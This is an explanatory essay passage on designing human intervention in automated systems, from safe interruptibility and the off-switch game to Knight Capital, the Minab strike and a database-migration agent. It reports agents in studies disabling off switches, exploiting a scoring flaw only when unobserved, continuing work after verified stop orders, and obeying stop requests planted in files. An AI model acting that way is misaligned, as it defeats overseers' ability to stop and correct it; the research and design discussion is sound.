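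On three tasks with a real robot arm, including unbuttoning a shirt, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a large pretrained model that controlled a two-armed robot. They compared Q-OIL with a method that copied the corrections and also learned by trial and error.

| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success with the other method | Training steps under human control (Q-OIL) | Training steps under human control (other method) |
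|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The bottle result comes from 30 attempts per method, and chance in the attempts alone can't explain it. The coffee result comes from only ten attempts per method, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much by chance about 18% of the time. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the paper appears to report takeover counts from a single training run per method. The advantage also depends on the corrections being imperfect, since methods that simply copied the corrections did about as well in simulations where they were flawless.

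### Learning to avoid interruption

People more often worry that a system will learn to avoid being stopped than that it will seek out rescues. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, someone has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather have the boxes carried in.

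The robot has learned that going outside yields little reward, not that interruptions are bad in themselves. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn in the same way that doing so yields a high reward.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that throwing away the interrupted runs is also likely to bias what the system learns. If people stop an agent only when things are going badly, the remaining runs are the ones that went well, so a risky habit looks safe.

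Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy instead of a fact about the world. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. After each step, they move the entry for the last action towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\,Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

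Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next situation $s'$, even if the robot didn't take it. Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually took. Suppose the robot is outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning values the trip at 1 because carrying was possible, whether or not someone then stopped the robot. Sarsa averages the two outcomes and gets 0.5, less than the 0.6 for staying inside. (This ignores the discount and anything after one trip.)

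Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually learns the same behaviour as if nobody had ever interrupted it. Sarsa does so only with a small change, in which the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

The proof assumes that the robot can get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. It also assumes that interruptions don't happen every time at first, because the robot would then never find out what it would have earned. Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to a much larger class of environments, but only for an idealised agent that no computer could run. They left open whether it holds for policy search, a family of methods that adjust the whole policy directly towards higher reward. Developers often train language-model agents with such methods, which the guarantee for Q-learning doesn't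 cover.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested four methods in small grid worlds. In one world, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky on the way to its goal, which earned a small reward but made many of its later moves random.

| Learning method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
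|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with an action from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which keep whatever earns most reward | Yes | No |

No method handled both interruption and drunkenness correctly. In both cases, the action the agent chooses isn't the one that happens, and each method either takes this into account or ignores it. A robot that doesn't learn to avoid its off switch may therefore also fail to learn to protect its own motors.

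In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour before letting it do a real task, and stopped it if it exploited a flaw in the scoring. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that did the task as intended in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning produced an agent that exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor always caught it. The Q-learning agent received less reward, but Langlois and Everitt say it is arguably preferable because it makes the flaw obvious. These toy worlds show what a method tends to learn in the long run rather than what a large model will do.

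### The off-switch game

A system that can plan might find a reason to avoid being switched off even if no one has interrupted it. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when a robot would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

In the game, a robot wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth

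$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$$

and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The robot therefore prefers to keep its switch, because the human's decision gives it information that it needs.

If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate $r$, some good actions don't happen and some bad ones do:

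$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1 - r) - 0.4 \times 20 \times r = 6 - 14r$$

Deferring is still better than switching off as long as the human errs less than 43% of the time.

The original game has no penalty for waiting. If waiting carries a penalty of $w$, deferring is worth $6 - 14r - w$. The table also includes a more confident robot, which estimates a 90% chance that the action is good.

| Choice | Action is good with 60% probability | Action is good with 90% probability |
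|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer, perfect judge, no waiting cost | 6 | 9 |
| Defer, judge errs 10% of the time | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| The same, and waiting costs 2 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| The same, and waiting costs 5 | −0.4 | 2.9 |

When waiting doesn't reduce the payoff, both robots defer to a human who errs 10% of the time. If waiting reduces the payoff by 2, the confident robot does better to bypass the human. If it reduces the payoff by 5, the unsure robot does better to switch off. Waiting reduces the payoff a lot in reactive tasks, so the case for deferring is weakest there. The payoff for switching off may not be 0, for example if the robot is a car in the fast lane.

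Bypassing the human isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Bypassing the human becomes dangerous when the robot misjudges its chance of being right. If it estimates that chance at 90% when the true figure is 60%, and waiting reduces the payoff by 2, it acts and gets −2 on average, whereas deferring would have given it 2.6.

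Human error is the most obvious objection. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The last rows of the table show that this uncertainty is not sufficient.

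Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot very uncertain about what people want makes it less useful to them, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The uncertainty also may not last. A robot that can learn about people's wishes in other ways might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. The researchers acknowledge this gap, and their game covers only one decision. They also point out that a robot that knows exactly what people want may still need a switch, because it may lack a fact that the person at the switch has.

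A deeper objection is that the game assumes the robot is trying to serve the human. If training has given it some other goal, it learns nothing about that goal from the human's decision, and the argument for deferring fails however uncertain the robot is about what the human wants. The game is more useful as a description of what designers should aim for than as a prediction about agents trained in other ways.

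### Whether current agents stop when told to

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models by inserting a request to stop into recorded runs. They tested each model on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources, with six wordings of the request and ten positions per run, for 63,000 tests in total. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator.

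On average, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on bug fixes, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model, failed to comply in 11.7% of the command-line tests, while Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 stayed at or below 1.1% in every setting.

Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Some of that may be reasonable caution, because an attacker can also write "stop", and an agent that stops for anyone isn't safer than one that asks for proof. When the researchers hid stop requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed only one.

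Some agents kept working even after the signature was verified. One reason they gave was that the work was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had almost used up its token budget and was ordered to stop, it treated the warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly. This looks more like a habit of finishing tasks than a learned aversion to interruption, but the study didn't examine how the models were trained, and an agent's stated reason may not be the real one. The tests on benchmark tasks also replayed old runs without carrying out any commands.

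Even a failure rate of 1% is a good reason not to rely on the agent's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. These mechanisms work whether or not the agent agrees, just as limits enforced by a database do. The document also makes whoever controls the environment responsible for reversing the effects of the agent's actions when necessary.

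## Matching the kind of intervention to the task

A shutdown mechanism can work perfectly and still be the wrong intervention. If it stops a car in the fast lane, the driver behind may hit the car, and if it stops a database migration between two related commands, the company may lose orders.

Herrmann arranges interventions in a grid with two rows, one for real-time control and one for decisions about separate cases, such as job applications. Both rows range from a simple interruption or rejection to new thresholds and rules. But separate cases can also be urgent, so the table below divides tasks by how long they can wait.

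| Intervention and task | Works when | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, reactive | The person is ready, and the window is longer than their slow responses | Constant readiness, and practice | The person takes control too late or steers badly in the first seconds |
| Takeover, deliberative | The job can pause in a known state, and the person can do the rest | Time to work out what the system has done | The person starts before understanding the half-finished work |
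| Correction, reactive | The person removes errors faster than they grow | A steady stream of quick judgements | The correction arrives late, or the system undoes it |
| Correction, deliberative | The person can see what an action will do before it runs | Reading time, and a pause for each question | The person approves out of habit |
| Longer-horizon input, reactive | The hazard is of a known type, so people can choose the response beforehand | Good actions that a strict limit also prevents | The system doesn't recognise the situation that the limit was for |
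| Longer-horizon input, deliberative | The person knows what result they want and can check progress towards it | Planning time, and a stop at each checkpoint | The agent keeps following a plan that no longer fits |

In reactive tasks, people make most of the effort whether or not anything goes wrong. A driver has to stay ready for the whole trip, whereas an engineer supervising a migration has to work mainly when a question comes up. A human safeguard that takes little effort in a migration can therefore take a great deal in a car.

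### Four questions about an action

Four questions are enough to choose between the rows in most cases. Can the person respond within the intervention window? Can anyone undo the action? Does the person know something that the system doesn't? Is there a safe way to wait?

Whether a person can intervene in time depends on whether the system can safely wait and how quickly the person can respond. If the system can safely wait for an answer, even a slow response is soon enough. If it can't wait and people would respond too slowly, they can only help beforehand, by setting limits and building an automated response that works within them.

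The system can usually take an action that is easy to undo and let a person review the result later. If nobody can undo the action and waiting is safe, the system should wait for a person's approval before acting.

If a person has no knowledge that the system lacks, they add only delay and mistakes. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. This is a demanding comparison, because people may not know beforehand whether the human or the AI is better, and we can learn little about rare disasters from an average. Even so, a designer should be able to name what a person will contribute before requiring their approval.

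How much a person should change also depends on what they know. Someone who knows that one action is wrong can correct it. Someone who sees that the system has misunderstood the whole situation should take over, because its next action will probably be wrong too. A fact that will matter for weeks, such as which customer list is current, should go in the plan. Someone who knows only that something is wrong should stop the system if stopping is safe, since they can't tell which correction would help.

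| Situation | Choice |
|---|---|
| Waiting is unsafe and people respond too slowly | Automatic protection, within limits that people set beforehand |
| Waiting is unsafe but people respond in time | A correction for one bad action, a takeover if more would follow |
| Waiting is safe and nobody can undo the action | An approval gate |
| Waiting is safe and undoing is cheap | Let the system act, and review the result later |
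| The person knows nothing extra | An automatic check, or a different person |

When an answer falls between yes and no, as many do, the break-even calculation for a single action is a better guide than the table. The answers can also change during the task.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software update missed one of its servers. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, reconstructed the events in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

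Knight's order router ran on eight servers. From 27 July, staff installed new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when these added up to the full amount. But Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function, so Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely.

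Up to this point the task was deliberative. A second technician could have checked the eight servers without time pressure, but no written procedure required it. Even on the morning of 1 August, staff had an hour and a half left. From 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

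When the market opened at 9:30, the task became reactive. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If these positions grew evenly, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, so a control that automatically stopped the router at that limit would have ended the trading within about a second. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for this router.

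No one could have stopped the router within a second, but staff had 45 minutes, which was plenty of time to disconnect it. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell which trades were responsible, because the account mixed trades from several sources, and the monitoring screen lagged and didn't show the limits. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and Power Peg started running on those as well.

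Removing the code was a correction, which works only if the person knows what is wrong, whereas someone could have disconnected the router knowing only that something was wrong. Disconnecting it would have left some customers' orders unfilled, but that loss was limited, while the unwanted positions could grow without limit. If they had grown evenly, they would have reached about $740 million after five minutes, a ninth of the final total.

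This is easier to see in hindsight. Disconnecting for a false alarm would have cost Knight business, and the SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident, including on when to disconnect. A workable rule might be to disconnect if unexplained positions pass $50 million and nobody can account for them within a minute. Someone has to write such a rule in advance, because an emergency is a bad time to debate what a false alarm would cost.

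In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but missed the chance to consider whether other systems could also send wrong orders. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

### The school in Minab

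People can usually deliberate before approving an air strike on a building, because the building will still be there tomorrow. In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, they had to do this work at great speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, military software from Palantir. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence.

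The rate alone doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. If one check takes half an hour, 21 people working around the clock can check 1,000 targets in a day, and the military can start checking before the war starts. According to former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a fixed military site would probably have been on a list compiled over decades. Human reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

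The sites hit on the first day included the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175 deaths. The Intercept also reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible, despite President Trump's claims to the contrary.

Most accounts agree that US intelligence on the site was out of date, but they disagree about how much AI contributed to the mistake. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources also blamed people for missing public information about the school, as well as new walls and a separate entrance visible in satellite images. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error.

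Later reports put more weight on the process. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained the alerts. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that others missed the note because the military's systems didn't exchange data. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had named outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting as contributing factors.

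The reports even differ on what the AI did. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, which it had not done by late November.

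These accounts are partly compatible. Someone failed to update a record, which is human error, and a hurried process may then have failed to catch the outdated record. The pace was a cause of the strike if reviewers saw the warnings and skipped the check to save time. But if nobody had connected the 2019 note with the target, a reviewer with a whole day might also have approved the target.

Either way, the four questions call for a gate. Nobody can undo a missile strike, a strike on a building can wait, and at least one analyst reportedly knew something that the targeting record didn't contain. A warning is weaker than a gate because people can click past it. The platform could instead have held back every fixed target with old evidence until someone had compared new images with earlier ones. Herrmann's grid includes this kind of intervention, a rejection that lasts until new information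 is available. The same hold would be a mistake for a missile launcher that is about to fire, so the rule should depend on the type of target, not the pace of the campaign.

A pause can also follow a mistake. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a rule needs a trigger, and there may have been one in Minab, where a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school. Pausing all strikes could be dangerous in a war, but pausing only those on fixed sites where the evidence was equally old would have risked much less. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

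### Stopping halfway

An intervention that is too abrupt can also harm deliberative work. Knight's trouble began with an unfinished update that left the old code on one of eight servers. Reverting the other seven wasn't safe either, because incoming orders already carried the flag that activated Power Peg. Knight needed to finish the update or cut off the orders.

Suppose the engineer in charge of the database migration presses stop while the agent is moving the web shop to the new database. Five of the shop's ten web servers now save orders in the new database and five in the old one. At four orders a minute, if the engineer investigates for half an hour, each database will receive 60 orders, and two customers may have bought the same item when only one was left. The engineer would have done better to let the agent finish the switch, which takes another minute, or to close the shop before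 pressing stop.

Let $h$ be the harm the agent does per minute if it carries on, $\tau$ the number of minutes to the next point at which stopping is safe, and $C$ the extra repair cost of stopping now. Stopping at once is better if

$$h\tau > C$$

Suppose the agent needs four more minutes to finish copying a table, and a half-copied table costs 30 to clean up. If the agent has only put two columns in the wrong order, each extra minute might add 1 to the repair cost, or 4 in total, so it should finish the table before stopping. If the copying is slowing the live shop and costs 50 a minute in lost sales, finishing would cost 200, so the engineer should stop it immediately. An agent therefore needs two stop buttons, one that acts now and one that acts at the next safe point. The second is useful only if the builder has defined safe points, for example by copying each table in a transaction.

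Herrmann also distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a process completely, from an intervention, which should leave the system able to resume. For a software agent, this means recording the plan, the finished steps, any running jobs and any settings it has changed, so that whoever continues doesn't have to guess.

Tests of interrupted agents have mostly overlooked the half-finished work that agents leave behind. The benchmark tests by Biyani and colleagues only replayed old runs, so there was no such work to inspect. A fuller test would stop agents at random steps of a real job, have a person complete it, and measure the data lost and the hours spent on repair.

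### Layers for different speeds

A single task often includes some hazards that leave a second to respond, some that leave a minute, and some that leave a day. Designers can handle them in layers, with automatic protection for the fastest hazards, human corrections and takeovers for those that leave several seconds or minutes, and plans and limits set by humans to govern both.

For the fastest layer, Hobbs and Li describe run time assurance. A complicated controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes each command. A much simpler monitor that engineers fully understand passes on commands that stay within the safety limits and changes those that don't. Engineers then only have to prove that the monitor is safe, which is far easier than proving that the network is. Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft works this way.

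The layers' failure rates can be multiplied together only if the layers fail for different reasons. In the example of the lorry 150 metres ahead, 19% of drivers responded too late. If an emergency brake misses 5% of such lorries (a made-up figure), and its misses are unrelated to the driver's, both fail in about 1% of cases. But the driver is needed only because the car's main software hasn't reacted to the lorry. If the brake uses the same cameras and misses the lorry half the time when the main software does, both fail in 9.5% of cases. A brake with its own radar would therefore add much more protection than a second program that uses the same camera images.

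Layers can also interfere with each other. A driver may steer left around the lorry just as the brake locks on, and each may spoil the other's manoeuvre. Hobbs and Li recommend a response that the human can easily understand, such as the fighter's fixed roll and pull-up. They also want people to be able to adjust how much risk the automatic layer tolerates, because a manoeuvre that is a nuisance on one mission may be welcome on another. This lets people shape the fastest layer's behaviour in advance, even though nobody could correct it in the moment.

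Each handover between layers takes time and can leave people unsure who is in charge. Suppose a car hands over control when visibility falls below 100 metres and takes it back as soon as visibility rises above 100. In patchy fog, it might switch several times a minute. Separate thresholds for handing over and taking back control prevent this. The car could hand over at 100 metres and offer to drive again only after visibility has stayed above 200 metres for five minutes.

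People also lose track of changes that nobody announces. The Lion Air crew unknowingly switched MCAS off and on by moving the flaps. Herrmann proposes giving every intervention an end, such as a time limit or an event, after which the system visibly resumes, so the user can't forget to switch it back. This is risky for safety limits, because a ban on deletions that expires unnoticed is worse than one that somebody has to lift.

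### Fixed or adaptive sharing of control

A fixed design always divides control between the person and the system in the same way, while an adaptive design changes the division depending on the situation or the person. Adapting requires the system to judge the situation correctly and people to keep up with the changes.

The earlier example of deleting old tables gives a rough idea of how good that judgement must be. Suppose that in one deletion out of ten, the disk is full and customers can't order. Asking first costs 239.9 in those cases and an average of 40.9 in the ordinary ones. Deleting without asking costs 100 in both.

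| Rule | Average cost per deletion |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 100 |
| Always ask | 60.8 |
| Ask unless the disk is full | 46.8 |

The last figure assumes that the system always recognises a full disk. Let $s$ be the share of urgent cases, $m$ the rate at which the system misjudges either kind of case, $A$ the saving from acting alone in an urgent case and $B$ the loss from acting alone in an ordinary one. The adaptive rule beats always asking if

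$$s(1-m)A > (1-s)mB$$

With $s = 0.1$, $A = 139.9$ and $B = 59.1$, the system can be wrong up to about 21% of the time. If only one case in a hundred is urgent, the limit drops to about 2%. Adapting to rare emergencies therefore requires recognizing them very reliably, and a fixed rule may be better until someone has measured that reliability. A separate program should also do the measuring, because an agent that can declare a situation urgent can avoid asking.

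Few studies directly compare fixed and adaptive designs. Sun and colleagues' model of takeovers did better when it adjusted to each driver, but Scerri and colleagues never compared their flexible strategies directly with the fixed timeout. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 involved no adaptation by either side, and only 11 observed people for more than one episode. Some evidence therefore suggests that adapting to a person helps in the short run, but there is much less evidence on whether people can predict a system whose rules keep changing over months.

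Moghaddam and Alipour suggest that a system adapt at two speeds. It would use moment-to-moment readings to respond immediately, and patterns over whole sessions to adjust how it works with the person. Slower adaptation is easier for people to follow. For example, a car could learn over ten trips that its driver needs more warning, announce the new setting and keep to it, instead of changing the warning time at every request.

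### A design for the car

The car in the running example drives itself on motorways at 30 metres per second while its driver answers messages. The driver may look away but must take over on request.

| Situation | Trigger | What the driver does | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stationary lorry, seen late | A separate radar predicts a crash | Nothing is required | The brake stops the car |
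| A lane change | The car wants to pass or reach an exit | May cancel it | The car changes lanes if the gap is clear, and otherwise stays in its lane |
| Roadworks on the map | The last parking area before them | Takes over | The car parks there |
| Roadworks not on the map | The cameras detect them | Takes over | The car stops before them |
| Fog or heavy rain ahead | A weather report | Chooses to drive, wait or take another road | The car leaves the motorway or parks before the bad weather |

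The emergency brake acts on its own because the driver would have too little time to intervene. Hard braking takes 56 metres, so it should begin when the lorry is about 60 metres away. Until then, the driver and the main software can still respond.

A car that lets its driver answer messages should decide for itself when to change lanes, and miss its exit if there is no gap. A lane change can wait for the driver's confirmation, but a gate would add very little safety here, because a driver who is answering messages hasn't seen the neighbouring lane and knows less about it than the car does. In a car that requires the driver to watch the road, the driver may well see something the car has missed, so asking for confirmation makes more sense.

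Unexpected roadworks are the hardest case. Suppose the cameras detect them 300 metres ahead. If the car holds its speed and plans to brake at 4 m/s², it must start braking 112 metres before the roadworks, so the driver has just over six seconds to respond. With the made-up response times used earlier, the slowest 1% of drivers would need at least 6.4 seconds. A driver who took exactly 6.4 seconds would be 108 metres from the roadworks, or 3.6 seconds away at full speed.

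The car should instead start to slow as soon as it makes the request. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it would stop after 225 metres and 15 seconds, well short of the roadworks. A driver who took over after 6.4 seconds would be travelling at 17 m/s with 149 metres left, or almost nine seconds at that speed. Slowing down endangers the traffic behind, so the car should use its hazard lights and move to the hard shoulder if it can.

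Mapped roadworks are much easier to handle because the map gives minutes of warning. If the last parking area is 5 kilometres before the roadworks, the car can request a takeover well before reaching it and park there if the driver doesn't respond. Parking is a safer fallback than stopping in a motorway lane, and the driver can take over once the car is parked.

The driver and the manufacturer should make some decisions before the trip. The driver can set the gap to the car ahead and ask for early warnings. The manufacturer sets limits on the weather and roads in which the system can drive, which the driver can tighten but not loosen.

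### A design for the database migration

The agent must copy 60 tables from the old server to the new one while the web shop stays open. Almost everything in this job can wait for a human, so the design relies on checkpoints and reversible steps, with automatic protection against the one hazard that can't wait.

| Point in the migration | Trigger | What the engineer does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
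| Before the first write | Checkpoint | Confirms both servers, the list of tables and the plan | The agent waits |
| After one small table | Checkpoint, one day later | Asks staff who used the new copy whether it works | The agent waits |
| The live server's disk is 85% full | A separate program measures it | Decides how to continue after the pause | Copying stays paused |
| A doubtful command | The agent or a monitor | Answers, or edits both the command and the plan | The agent works on another table, or stops after the current one |
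| Before the shop switches over | Fixed rule | Reads the results of independent checks and approves | The shop stays on the old server |
| One month later | Fixed rule | Approves deletion of the old tables | The old tables stay |

The agent's account can't delete tables or switch off checks on the data, even if the plan includes those steps. If the copying is too slow with the checks on, the agent has to ask the engineer, who then learns of a problem that might otherwise have stayed hidden for weeks.

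The disk needs automatic protection because the engineer may not answer in time. If 150 gigabytes are free when the alarm goes off and copying fills half a gigabyte a second, the disk will be full in five minutes. If the engineer takes five minutes to answer on average, and the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same however long the wait has been, 37% of answers will come too late. The program should therefore pause the copying before notifying the engineer. It has to pause the background jobs as well as the agent, since those jobs may be filling the disk. Once the agent and the jobs have stopped, the task is deliberative again.

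The engineer should review the work most carefully before the switch-over, while anyone can still throw away the new copy and start again, because going back afterwards would lose new orders. A script that doesn't rely on what the agent reports should count the rows, look for orders without customers and compare a sample of records in full. The engineer reads those results, closes the shop for the few minutes the switch takes, and keeps a single command ready to reverse it.

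If the company also copies each new order to the old server, it can switch back for longer without losing orders. A mistake in the new database during the first week would then require a second switch and perhaps closing the shop for an hour, but the company would keep that week's orders. This works only while the copies arrive, so the program that monitors the disk should also compare the number of orders on both servers every few minutes and alert the engineer when they differ.

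The engineer has four planned approvals in a job of four hundred commands, plus any questions the agent asks, which is few enough to read each one properly. If the agent asks about thirty commands on the first night, the plan is flawed, and the engineer should rewrite it before answering more questions.
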